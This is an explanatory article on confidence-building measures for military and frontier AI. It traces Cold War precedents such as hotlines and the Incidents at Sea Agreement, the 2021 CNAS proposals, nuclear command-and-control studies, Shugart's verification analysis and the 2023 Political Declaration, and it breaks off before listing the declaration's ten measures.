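# Confidence-building measures for military AI and for frontier AI: why there are two lists and where they could merge

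## What confidence-building measures are, and the two kinds of AI they are proposed for

A confidence-building measure is a step that makes one state's conduct more predictable to another. A government may announce a missile test in advance, exchange figures on troops and equipment with a neighbour, invite foreign officers to watch an exercise, or keep a line open for crisis messages. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the best-known early examples after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The term entered diplomacy in 1975 with the Helsinki Final Act, in which 35 states agreed to voluntary exchanges of information about their major military activities. Since about 2019, governments, think tanks and AI companies have proposed similar measures for artificial intelligence, in two lists that have developed largely separately. The military list covers autonomous weapons, military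 decision systems and nuclear command, while the frontier list covers the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them.

*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, by Puscas at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, uses the standard definition of confidence-building measures as planned procedures that keep hostilities from starting or escalating, lower military tension and build trust between countries. A state can adopt them alone, with one rival or within a larger group. They are usually voluntary, but Puscas reports stern political reactions when governments abruptly gave up practices that had lasted several decades, such as reporting their nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

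Confidence-building measures differ from arms control. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reserves the term "arms control" for agreements in which states forgo developing, producing, fielding or using certain weapons. A confidence-building measure normally does not restrict which weapons states have. The line between the two is not perfectly clear, since some confidence-building measures also set limits. The Vienna Document of 1999, for instance, restricted how often European states could hold exercises with more than 40,000 troops or 900 battle tanks, but it did not limit how many tanks a state could own.

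Domestic AI regulation governs the relationship between companies and consumers, while confidence-building measures address risks that arise between states. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) draws this distinction in the proceedings of a workshop hosted by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California. A law may require a company to test a product before sale, but a foreign defence ministry will learn nothing from the test unless somebody shares the result.

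### How a measure interrupts a crisis

All these measures are meant to address a lack of information. A government cannot observe a rival's intentions directly and sees only some of its capabilities, so it infers both from what it can observe: ships leaving port, troops near a border, a track on a radar screen. Many of these signs are ambiguous. A missile launch, for example, could be a test or an attack. When trusting a rival by mistake could be fatal, planners tend to assume the more threatening explanation and raise the alert or move forces. The rival sees those movements but not the fear behind them, and takes them for preparations to attack. Two governments can come close to war this way even though neither wants it.

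In 1995 Russian officers mistook the launch of a Norwegian research rocket for an attack with American submarine-launched missiles. *Mitigating Miscalculation*, a study of launch notices by Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026), describes this case and a measure that Washington and Moscow had already adopted for their own missiles. Under a 1988 agreement, each side tells the other at least 24 hours ahead the planned date, launch area and impact area of every test of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The agreement did not cover the Norwegian rocket. A notice gives radar operators a prediction they can check, provided that it reaches them in time. If a missile rises on the announced day from the announced place and heads for the announced impact area, it is very probably the test, although the notice does not prove that the launch is harmless. Observers at a military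 exercise can similarly check whether the troops train and then go home. A hotline is used later, after an alarm has been raised, and lets one leader ask another what is happening.

These measures do not restrain a government that has decided to attack, and such a government could send a false notice. CNAS bases its case for them on a shared interest. Both superpowers accepted that war might come, but neither wanted it to start by accident. Where that interest is weak, the measures work poorly. CNAS's example is cyberspace, where states could not agree on basic definitions and some preferred to avoid limits on their own behaviour.

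AI affects this chain at several points. CNAS argues that as military capability moves from hardware into software, policymakers may find it harder to judge relative strength, because there is less to count. It acknowledges that AI tools for intelligence analysis could instead make military power easier to judge, and does not try to settle which effect will be stronger. Intentions also become harder to read. An autonomous system is a machine that, once activated, carries out a task without further human intervention. If one fires on a foreign patrol, the victim must guess whether a commander intended the shot, and the commander's own government may not know at first either.

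The same spiral can also develop more slowly, without a crisis. Armed forces check that a system works safely and as intended before and during use, a process known as test and evaluation. A government that suspects its rivals of skimping on these checks has a reason to skimp too, to avoid fielding its systems last. CNAS calls this a "race to the bottom" on safety, and thinks the phrase describes the danger better than "arms race" does.

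### The precedents

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link between their leaders. The American position, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, was that governments should generally reserve the link for emergencies, such as a military crisis developing too fast for normal consultation. It ran over telegraph and radiotelegraph circuits, and Puscas records that the two sides used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973. Alberque and colleagues list seventeen hotlines that states or alliances opened between 1963 and 2024, including lines between the United States and China in 1998 and between China and the Philippines in 2024. The number of hotlines is weak evidence that they work. CNAS concedes that military dialogues in general are hardest to hold when both sides most need them.

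Writers on autonomous weapons borrow most directly from a naval precedent, the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. During the 1960s the Soviet Union built an ocean-going fleet and began to challenge the US Navy at close quarters. Ships shouldered one another aside, crews shone lights at the bridges of opposing vessels, and aircraft made mock attacks. Alberque and colleagues add that the Americans did such things too. The United States proposed talks in March 1968. Two months later a Soviet bomber crashed while flying dangerously low over the carrier USS Essex off Norway. The Soviet Union did not accept the invitation until November 1970, and the two governments signed the agreement in May 1972.

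According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement requires captains and pilots to steer to avoid collision, stay out of the other side's formations and use accepted international signals when they manoeuvre close together. They may not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over the other side's ships. Each side gives three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through naval attachés, and their delegations meet every year to review how the rules have worked. The agreement does not cover the size, weaponry or structure of either fleet.

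In 1985 the US Navy Secretary, John Lehman, said the frequency of incidents was "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Lehman spoke for one of the parties and gave no figures in that remark, but the agreement's long life also suggests that it has worked. It is still in force, and the annual meeting has been missed in only three years. Alberque and colleagues suggest that it has lasted because the two navies negotiated it and run it themselves, at some distance from politics. Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, an essay on the American negotiating records, gives a less favourable assessment. It argues that both governments sought the reduction in incidents that best suited their other strategic aims, and that tension between them changed form without easing. The two assessments are compatible, because rules against ramming can prevent collisions that might start an unintended war, even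 if the navies remain rivals.

Data exchanges and the use of observers developed mainly in Europe. The Helsinki measures of 1975 covered voluntary information, notification and observation. The Stockholm Document of 1986 added verifiable provisions, and the Vienna Document of 1990 added on-site inspections and a yearly exchange of military information. Shoker and colleagues also count as a confidence-building measure the data on troop movements that states had to share under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe. That was an arms control treaty, so a single text can contain both arms control and confidence-building measures.

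In June 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to set up a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where staff from both countries would work around the clock and share early-warning data on missile launches. Talks on implementing it stalled the following year over missile defence, funding, liability and taxes, and the two governments eventually abandoned the project. The much more limited launch agreement of 1988 kept working. From this and similar comparisons, Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined bilateral agreements last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail because the parties lack shared security interests. Their cases are few, and modest agreements may last partly because they require so little. Still, their conclusion is the best historical guidance available for anyone drafting a measure for AI.

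The guidance may carry over only in part. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020) examined the conditions that produced the early measures and concluded that similar measures are unlikely to succeed today unless states adapt them. One of their reasons is that states have little combat experience with new military technology and so cannot be certain how it changes the implicit rules of warfare. They expect dialogue to help states learn this faster.

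### A mixed result: the China–India border

China and India have one of the fuller sets of border accords outside Europe. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, listed them in December 2024, as Business Standard reported: a 1993 agreement on peace and tranquillity, a 1996 agreement on confidence-building measures, a 2012 mechanism for consultation and a 2013 understanding on border defence. The 1996 agreement bars both armies from firing guns or detonating explosives within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, the de facto border in the Himalayas.

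In early May 2020 the two armies confronted each other in the Galwan Valley. According to an Indian government statement posted by the Embassy of India, Dublin (2020), commanders on the ground handled the confrontation under the existing agreements, and senior commanders met on 6 June and agreed on a way to de-escalate. The soldiers still fought on the night of 15 June. Twenty Indian soldiers died and 76 were injured in a brawl with sticks, rocks and bare hands, Liu wrote in the *South China Morning Post*. Nobody used a firearm. *India-China Border Agreements* (Kumar, 2020) ranks the standoff as the most serious in casualties since the clashes of 1967. According to The Wire, Jaishankar accused China of planned action that violated all the agreements against changing the status quo. This sequence of events is India's version, and responsibility for the clash is disputed.

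According to CNAS, the accords did not prevent the conflict, but the norms they promoted probably kept the death toll down. That seems right, though nobody can know what would have happened without the accords. The general commitment to respect the line failed, perhaps because each army had a different idea of what that meant. The ban on firearms is narrow, and any soldier can tell whether someone has broken it. It held on the night of 15 June even as soldiers killed one another. For the 2020 clashes as a whole, CNAS claims only that both sides generally avoided firearms.

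### The grouping of measures, and the two kinds of AI

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a repository of military confidence-building measures from every region. UNODA's *Military confidence building measures* sorts them into five groups: communication and coordination, observation and verification, military constraint, training and education, and cooperation and integration. Shoker and colleagues drew on this repository for AI and sorted the measures into four groups.

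- Communication and coordination: in the UN repository this covers hotlines, points of contact and advance notices.
- Observation and verification: invitations to exercises, demonstrations of new weapons, and missions that check what a state has declared.
- Cooperation and integration: joint work, such as shared exercises or research centres.
- Transparency: this is not a separate group in the UN repository, which places exchanges of information under communication.

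The workshop paper notes that many measures fit more than one group. Its version of the groups has no heading for military constraint, which in the UN repository includes restrictions on the type of weapons in use. The firearms rule on the Himalayan border, the part of those accords that held in the Galwan clash, would therefore have no obvious place among the paper's groups.

The military list applies these ideas to systems that armed forces hold. Some are weapons, such as an armed drone that selects its own route or target. Others are decision systems, such as software that sifts surveillance data for signs of an attack. The most serious cases are in nuclear command and control, meaning the people, warning sensors, communications and procedures through which leaders decide on nuclear use and order it. All of these systems belong to a military with a chain of command. A defence ministry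 can announce where a system will operate or describe how it was tested, and its counterpart in a neighbouring country knows whom to contact. An autonomous patrol boat is similar to a Soviet destroyer in this respect, but unlike the destroyer's, its conduct depends on programming that the other side cannot see and its own operators may not fully understand.

A general-purpose model is an AI model that developers train on broad data and that people can use for many tasks, from drafting letters to writing software. The 2023 sources use the term "foundation model"; GPT-4, which powered ChatGPT that year, is an example. The most capable such models at a given time are called frontier models. Their developers are mostly companies, and their users may be schoolchildren, banks, foreign governments or armies. Shoker and colleagues therefore conclude that many measures will have to involve people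 outside government, and that either AI companies or states could carry them out. Several measures on their list are things companies already did for their own reasons. One is red teaming, in which testers try to draw out a model's dangerous abilities or failures before others find them. Another is the system card, a developer's published account of a model's intended uses, limits and test results.

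The Cold War measures also relied on participants knowing their own capabilities. A navy that announced an exercise knew what its ships could do, but the developer of a general-purpose model may not have the same knowledge of its model. Shoker and colleagues point out that a model's capabilities are not obvious even after training, and that further red teaming and safety evaluations often reveal new ones. A company can report in good faith on what its model can do and still miss something that a user finds the next week.

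## The first lists for military AI, 2019–2023

In January 2021, the CNAS paper *AI and International Stability* set out thirteen possible confidence-building measures for military AI. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, wrote it with Paul Scharre, who had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. Horowitz and colleagues had made the general case for dialogue a few months earlier, and the thirteen measures suggest what that dialogue could cover. Horowitz and Scharre presented them as preliminary ideas, discussed their drawbacks as well as their benefits, and did not advocate any of them. Later work on the military list relies heavily on the paper.

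### What the authors feared

Neither author thought that an AI arms race was under way. Military spending on AI was modest, and armed forces were adopting it much as they had adopted computers. Both authors worried about what might happen once AI systems were in use.

One worry was that combat would become too fast for people to control, which Chinese scholars had called a battlefield "singularity" and some Americans "hyperwar". A commander may want to keep people in charge, but if the enemy's machines decide faster, even badly, waiting for a human decision could lose the battle. Each side then hands over more decisions to machines because it expects the other to do so. Mistakes that happen in any operation, such as firing on one's own troops, could spread before anyone could step in. Ending a war might also become harder, because nobody can recall an autonomous vehicle that has lost its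 radio link. Horowitz and Scharre concede that this problem is old. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans after their governments had made peace, because the news travelled slowly.

Another worry was that machine learning systems are brittle. They can outperform people in a laboratory and then fail when conditions change. This matters most in places such as the South China Sea or the India–Pakistan border, where rival forces meet regularly without being at war. A human officer can follow an instruction to defend the country's claims without starting a war. Horowitz and Scharre wrote that no AI system could understand such broad guidance, but that was two years before GPT-4, and the claim needs to be tested again on newer models. Their more durable point is that a commander who programs a vehicle in advance cannot foresee every encounter, and so commits to certain responses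 before knowing the situation.

They also feared a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which governments would rush testing. The pressure to rush is greatest just before and during wars. Competition may have hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. In the Second, Germany moved money from proven technologies to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

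The last worry was about using AI to warn of nuclear attack. Machine learning usually needs large amounts of data, and hardly any exists for such a rare event. Warning systems without AI had already produced false alarms. People also tend to trust a machine's output more than they should, which is known as automation bias. Horowitz and Scharre cite Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who disregarded a false alarm of an American nuclear attack in 1983, as an example of the value of human judgment in a crisis.

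### The thirteen measures

The list has three parts:

- Broad measures: promotion of norms, Track II talks between people who are not officials, military-to-military dialogue, and a code of conduct.
- Measures for the limits of AI: public statements on the importance of testing, openness about test processes, international test standards, shared civilian research on AI safety, an autonomous incidents agreement, marking of autonomous systems, and off-limits areas.
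- Nuclear measures: human control of every launch decision, and no uncrewed launch platforms of the kind that return to base.

The broad measures give states ways to talk but leave open what they would agree on. Promotion of norms had already begun when the list came out. In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed principles for military AI to the Pentagon, which in early 2020 adopted principles requiring its systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The United States later extended this approach to other governments through the Political Declaration of 2023. Horowitz and Scharre think such statements are useful at home as well as abroad, because officials who want more caution can cite them in internal disputes. A government that proclaims ethical AI while using the technology for repression will damage both its own credibility and the norm.

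Participants in Track II talks cannot commit their governments to anything, which keeps the risk low but also limits what the talks can achieve. Some participants may later enter government and take what they learned with them. Military-to-military dialogue can achieve more. If a navy sends an autonomous vessel into disputed waters, the other side's officers can ask privately how it will behave, without either side needing to look tough for an audience at home.

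A code of conduct would put shared principles in writing. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a vague text might take momentum from more specific measures, and that disputes over details might drive states into rival forums, as happened with rules for cyberspace. They add that a state that limited its own military AI because it trusted the code would be exposed if others cheated, and they think democracies are more likely than other states to keep such promises. They therefore expect an informal code to be easier to reach than one that restrains capabilities.

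### The testing dilemma

Four of the measures are meant to slow the race to the bottom. Leaders could say publicly that military AI needs strict test and evaluation, and fund test institutions to support the statement. Governments could publish their testing methods without disclosing what they test. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of weapons, promoting strict reviews as a norm while keeping its reviews of particular weapons private. States could agree on common test standards, building on civilian work. Civilian scientists from rival countries could also study AI safety together, as American and Soviet crews cooperated in the Apollo–Soyuz mission of 1975.

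All of these measures share the drawback that, if they succeed, they can make a rival's military AI more effective as well as safer. Suppose one navy explains how it tests target recognition in fog, and a rival copies the method. The rival's patrol boats are now less likely to fire on a fishing vessel by mistake, but also more likely to hit the first navy's ships in a war. Horowitz and Scharre do not settle whether an adversary's unsafe AI or its effective AI is the greater danger, and say that each state would have to weigh the two.

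They suggest that a state could limit the harm by sharing only a general account of its procedures. That is sensible, but it also reduces the benefit, because a description too general to help a rival build a better weapon will not do much to help it find a dangerous fault either. The remaining benefit is reassurance, because a rival has less reason to cut its own tests short if it believes the other side is testing properly.

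Some safety technology avoids the dilemma. At a March 2021 panel, transcribed in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021), Helen Toner of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology gave the example of the permissive action link, a device that controls who can use a nuclear weapon. By Toner's account, the United States developed it and then gave it to the Soviets, because neither side wanted a rogue officer to be able to fire a Soviet weapon. Toner thought that work on more robust AI might offer similar cases. The comparison is imperfect, because making a target-recognition system more robust usually makes it better, whereas a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more accurate or powerful.

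### An autonomous incidents agreement

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 worked because it gave captains simple rules for close encounters. Horowitz and Scharre propose an equivalent for autonomous systems, mainly in the air and at sea, with rules for how these vehicles should behave when they meet other forces. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas, consultation between militaries, and perhaps a hotline for incidents in progress. It could be useful without being legally binding, but Horowitz and Scharre think it would probably have to be in writing so that everyone knows what to expect.

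They draw a second precedent from maritime prize law, which began in the 12th century. States could not supervise warships and privateers, which spent long periods beyond the reach of orders. Prize law therefore fixed in advance which ships a captain could attack, how ships should identify themselves, when a captain could seize cargo, and how he must treat the crew. An autonomous vehicle without a radio link is in much the same position as an 18th-century captain, but it has only its programming to interpret the rules.

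The main advantage of such an agreement is that other states can check whether a vehicle obeys it. If two patrol boats differ only in whether they wait for a human order before firing, a foreign navy watching from a distance cannot tell them apart. Even if inspectors came aboard and read the code, the owner could load a different version the next day. If the rule is instead that patrol boats must keep a set distance from foreign warships, radar can show whether a boat complied, whoever or whatever was steering. Whether states can verify an agreement therefore depends largely on whether it is drafted to regulate visible conduct, such as staying 500 metres away, or something hidden, such as whether a human is in control.

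The best rules would also be self-enforcing, because a state that broke them would hurt itself. Horowitz and Scharre give the ban on perfidy as an example. Soldiers who fake a surrender in order to attack teach the enemy to ignore real surrenders, including their own.

A "shoot-second" rule might work in a similar way. A state would declare that its autonomous vehicles never fire first but will fire back if attacked. If every state adopted the rule, no vehicle would start a fight, and any attacker would know that the target would fire back. The paper compares such a declaration, which needs no treaty, to announcing that one will drive on the right and suggesting that others do the same. Just as drivers comply because they do not want to crash, governments would follow the rule for as long as they wanted to avoid an accidental war.

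The rule has weak points even then. If a vehicle mistakes a flare or a sensor fault for incoming fire, it will fire first, and a vehicle on the other side that follows the same rule will fire back. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledge in a note that handing self-defence to a machine raises new dangers in a crisis, because the machine cannot judge context as a ship's captain can. States may also gain by breaking the rule. Governments tried to regulate submarines early in the twentieth century, but in the First World War submarines could obey prize law only by surfacing, which left them open to attack. The advantage of ignoring the rules was too great, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed.

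The US–China record is a further reason for doubt. The two countries signed an agreement on maritime consultation in 1998 and a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014, and incidents continued. Doshi (2020), writing for the Brookings Institution, judged that three decades of such efforts had been of little use. Officials rarely used the crisis lines even in a crisis, as after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and the rules for ships and aircraft had not reduced dangerous behaviour. Horowitz and Scharre are more hopeful about the same agreements and see them as something to build on. They note that Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called in February 2020 for US–China confidence-building measures that would include military AI, with the 1972 agreement as a model. One officer's article is thin evidence of official Chinese interest, and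 Horowitz and Scharre claim only that there is interest in some quarters.

### Marking and off-limits areas

If outsiders cannot see whether a vehicle is acting on its own, its owner could show its degree of autonomy with paint, lights, flags or a radio broadcast. Militaries already signal in this way. A fighter pilot may tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath, and the opponent believes the signal because the missiles are visible.

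A state can display the wrong light whatever software a vessel runs, so others can trust a marking for autonomy only as far as the state has reason to be honest. A navy might label a remotely piloted boat as autonomous so that others keep clear of it, or label an autonomous boat as remotely piloted to appear restrained. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that marking needs strong incentives for honesty and few for deception, but they do not claim to have found them.

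An honest marking could still mislead. "Level of autonomy" is an unclear term, especially for a vehicle that switches between modes. Even trained operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. The paper cites the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, and says a misunderstanding may also have contributed to a US Army Patriot battery shooting down a US Navy F-18 in 2003. A foreign observer would know far less than those crews did. A signal that people trust but misread could be at least as dangerous as no signal. One alternative is to give a particular type of vehicle a fixed and known behaviour, much as some air forces keep nuclear-capable aircraft separate from the rest.

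States might make some areas off-limits to autonomous systems, such as a demilitarised zone, the flight paths of airliners, or waters that two countries both claim. Such a rule applies regardless of what a vehicle's software does, because the vehicle should not be there at all. But encounters are most dangerous where ownership is in dispute, and a government that withdraws part of its forces from a disputed area may seem to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre think off-limits areas have the best chance where both sides already accept that a dispute exists and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

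### Human control of nuclear launch

Under the first nuclear measure, the nuclear powers would agree that a human must make every decision to launch. This would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders.

There is a serious argument for keeping automatic retaliation as an option. Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to strike back. A government with few weapons, or with leaders in easy reach of enemy missiles, may fear that a surprise attack would destroy its chain of command before anyone could order a reply. Automatic retaliation removes the attacker's reason to try. It may also make the defending leaders more willing to wait when a warning is ambiguous, because they know that a reply is certain. Leaders who expect to lose their only chance to respond may launch on a false alarm. On this view, a ban on automatic systems could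 make nuclear war more likely. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automatic system on this logic, called Perimeter, which would have bypassed the senior leadership and left the final decision to a fairly junior officer. Accounts differ on how it worked and how much of it the Soviets deployed.

Horowitz and Scharre grant that the argument has a strategic logic, but they reply that states would give up very little by signing a pledge of human control. Most governments would sign only if the pledge matched what they already did, so a state that cheated would gain little advantage over the others. A state such as the United States, which wants human control for its own reasons, does not need to verify other states' promises before making its own.

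This deals with the risk to the states that sign, but it does not refute the case for automatic retaliation. As the paper notes, the government most afraid of a surprise attack has the best reason to stay out, or to sign and cheat. At the March 2021 panel, Horowitz suggested that American generals reject automation partly because they trust their forces to survive a first strike. A smaller nuclear power may lack that confidence, so the pledge is easiest for the states that least need to make it.

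An unverified pledge may still help. At the panel, Horowitz compared it with the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection regime. He said this gap had perhaps made violations more likely, but the convention had still created a strong norm. Scharre called human control of launch a bare minimum. If rivals could not agree on this in a non-binding statement, he said, it was hard to see them agreeing on anything more difficult. That same week, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body appointed by Congress that both men had consulted for, recommended that Washington affirm the principle and seek matching commitments from Russia and China. Part of this happened three years later, in 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch, according to the Arms Control Association's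 *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*.

The other nuclear measure would prohibit nuclear weapons on uncrewed submarines, bombers and other recoverable platforms. It would not affect missiles, which have never had crews. A crew on board can physically prevent a launch even if software fails or an intruder takes over the communications link. As far as Horowitz and Scharre knew in 2021, no state had deployed such an uncrewed platform, which made a ban easier to imagine. Russia, however, was reportedly developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone. Some states might want uncrewed platforms because they can stay hidden or airborne for longer than a crew can endure. Governments could reverse the ban if they later decided that such platforms were necessary and safe.

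### A list for nuclear command and control

A promise that a person will make the final decision does not cover how that person learns of an attack. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) examines this earlier step. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications. Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues wrote the paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, and the State Department's arms control bureau sponsored it. Later that year, Reddie also co-wrote the paper from the OpenAI workshop.

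Their study included a table-top exercise in which officials and AI researchers played advisers to a national leader during a crisis among four fictional countries. Each stage brought AI further into the nuclear system. Players first decided whether to adopt it at all, then dealt with software that merged several data streams, software that advised on decisions, and finally software that helped choose targets.

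The players trusted human sources more than machines. Some said that decision-makers know roughly how far to doubt a human report but not an algorithm, while others thought that people overrate intelligence from human sources. They worried that an enemy might plant false information for the system to learn from or act on. Some were willing to leave the AI running during the crisis to measure its accuracy, but not to act on its advice. One technical expert pointed out that the same algorithm can be fairly safe if staff treat its output as an idea to check and dangerous if they treat it as confirmation. A government that declares that it uses AI for early warning therefore tells its rivals little unless it also says what its officers do with the results.

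Players also raised the testing dilemma. They feared that adversaries would skip tests, but also that sharing test procedures would give away useful intelligence. The case for sharing is stronger for warning systems than for the patrol boats. A more accurate warning system mainly makes a rival less likely to launch by mistake, which benefits both sides, while a more accurate patrol boat is a threat in wartime. The technical participants also believed that states could agree on open test standards without revealing sensitive methods.

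From these discussions Wehsener and colleagues drew up twelve kinds of measure in four groups: limits on the use of AI, safety and responsible use, crisis communication, and education and exchange. Several match the earlier list, including human control, limits in contested areas and test standards. Others were new:

- Norms against poisoning the data that safety-critical systems depend on, with cooperation to detect it.
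- Emergency teams for AI incidents, perhaps as an extension of the national teams that already respond to cyberattacks.
- A shared centre to investigate who carried out an attack on an AI system.
- Direct contact between AI companies and researchers in different countries, and courses for officials in the basics of the technology.

They also placed every measure on a scale from low to high effort. Human control, for instance, runs from an official's statement that a person will be in the loop, through national declarations and bilateral agreements, to a multilateral accord. The scale gives governments that cannot negotiate with one another something to do alone. It is less useful as a guide to what works, because the exercise tested players' reactions to AI systems and not the measures themselves. The exercise also did not include Russia or China. Wehsener and colleagues note that both governments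 had largely avoided talks on these risks, so the list reflects what American officials and researchers thought the two might accept. The Institute for Security and Technology held another exercise in Washington in April 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and others, and described it in *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025).

### What became of the incidents agreement

In 2023 the incidents agreement received dedicated funding. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to study whether the idea was feasible. A fund of the donation platform Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for a workshop to test it. Officers, officials, diplomats and staff of leading AI companies attended. The Pentagon had just announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. One participant estimated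 that the group spent more person-hours on confidence-building measures for military AI that day than everyone before them combined.

The workshop draft covered legal details that the 2021 list left out. The 2014 US–China memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and a code for unplanned encounters at sea. The combined definition seems to exclude uncrewed craft, so a drone boat may fall outside rules that both navies have already accepted. Participants then played through a crisis set in 2030, in which China held live-fire exercises around the Spratly Islands and the United States sent forces to support the Philippines. Each group assumed that a different set of measures was already in place.

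The result was CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by Thomas Shugart. It no longer deals only with autonomous systems. It covers all uncrewed vehicles, including those with a remote pilot, because the difference lies in the software and nobody can verify it from a distance. Shugart sorted the things a state might promise by whether a rival could check them, and applied to the measures of 2021, the distinction looks like this:

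| Measure | What a rival can check | What a rival cannot readily check |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for encounters | Position, speed and everyday manoeuvres | When the vehicle will fire if attacked or approached |
| Marking | Whether the light, paint or broadcast is there | Whether the vehicle is really autonomous, and which state controls it |
| Off-limits areas | The presence of vehicles it has detected | The total number of vehicles in the area |
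| No nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms | For some vehicles, whether they carry weapons and of what type | Whether a weapon on board is nuclear |

The first row strengthens the case for an incidents agreement and weakens the case for the shoot-second rule. A navy can watch how a drone manoeuvres every day, but it learns how the drone responds to an attack only after someone attacks it. Shugart also argues that in modern naval warfare the side that strikes effectively first is likely to win, which gives each government a reason to doubt a promise to shoot second.

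Shugart recommends three steps. The United States would first declare rules for its own uncrewed systems, together with allies and partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then seek small changes to its existing agreements with China. A fuller agreement could follow, with working radio frequencies for contact between crewed and uncrewed craft, a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors, and a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* highlighted the advice to adopt the measures even if China refuses, which it could. Shugart reports that Chinese experts tend to see verification as an advantage for the stronger side and want trust to come before such measures, whereas Western governments usually hope the measures will create it.

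Under the fuller agreement, either side could exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from everything except the nuclear ban. This makes the agreement easier to sign but also easier to abandon. Rules for encounters did not stop Soviet warships from shouldering American ones in the 1980s, and Shugart doubts that any agreement would have prevented the collision of March 2023, when a Russian aircraft brought down an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. A broken agreement may even make matters worse if the injured side treats the breach as grounds for retaliation. Drones also give governments a way to show anger without killing anyone. Shugart warns that in a serious US–China crisis, one or both sides may set the rules aside to keep that option open.

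## Governments adopt military AI principles, 2023–2026

Until 2023 the military list consisted mostly of proposals by researchers. In February of that year, governments began to adopt shared texts at a summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea organised in The Hague. Further summits followed in Seoul in September 2024 and in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

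REAIM (2023) published a Call to Action, one of two texts that came out of The Hague. It stressed the responsible use of military AI and acknowledged that many of the risks were still unforeseeable. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), an article in the *American Journal of International Law*, 57 governments agreed to the Call to Action. They included the United States, China and every other permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited.

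At the summit, the US State Department presented the other text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and invited other states to endorse it. The declaration lists best practices adapted from Pentagon and NATO principles. Neither text is legally binding.

### From twelve points to ten

The February 2023 version of the Political Declaration had twelve points. The version that other governments endorsed that November has ten measures, lettered A to J. Depp (2024) compared the two in *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* and found that most of the changes came from negotiations over single words. States now promise "proactive" steps against bias instead of "deliberate" ones. The records of how a system was built must be transparent to defence staff as well as open to audit. The November version also mentions automation bias,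 which the February version did not.

Depp's view that the changes are either improvements or trivial, apart from the loss of a nuclear clause, is a little generous. The February version called for "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase highlighted in Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023), whereas the matching measure in November calls only for "appropriate care". The February text quoted in Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* also called on states to build systems that operators could switch off. In November, switching off became one example of a suitable safeguard. A promise to keep talking remains among the six undertakings that follow the ten measures, although Depp reports that the drafters dropped it.

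### The dropped nuclear clause

Under the deleted clause, states should keep people involved in, and in control of, every step "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. France, Britain and the United States had made the same commitment in a 2022 working paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The *American Journal of International Law* article treats the clause as the only significant innovation in the February text.

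"Executing" a decision means passing on the order and launching the weapon, which is also the step that the first nuclear measure on the 2021 CNAS list would protect. "Informing" a decision covers the earlier work of detecting a launch, judging whether it is real and preparing options for the leader. A president could keep the final decision and still depend on software for nearly everything known about the attack, for example through a language model's summary of the warning data. Players in the exercise by Wehsener and colleagues worried about this dependence.

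Under the clause, a state could still have used AI in this work, such as software that merges radar and satellite data, as long as people stayed in control of the critical steps. The text did not define those steps. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstated the clause in reporting that it would keep AI out of nuclear use altogether.

According to Depp, the clause was reportedly deleted because many of the signatories, which Depp does not name, did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to constrain them. For a government that wants to abolish these weapons, a rule about how to decide on their use implies that their use can be proper. The deletion changed little for the United States, whose 2022 Nuclear Posture Review already required human control. Depp suggested that the United States raise the clause in the regular talks among the five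 permanent members of the Security Council, but expected Russia to resist because it favours nuclear systems that make the extent of human control unclear.

### The ten measures

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* applies to "military AI capabilities" of every kind. Its ten measures fall into four groups:

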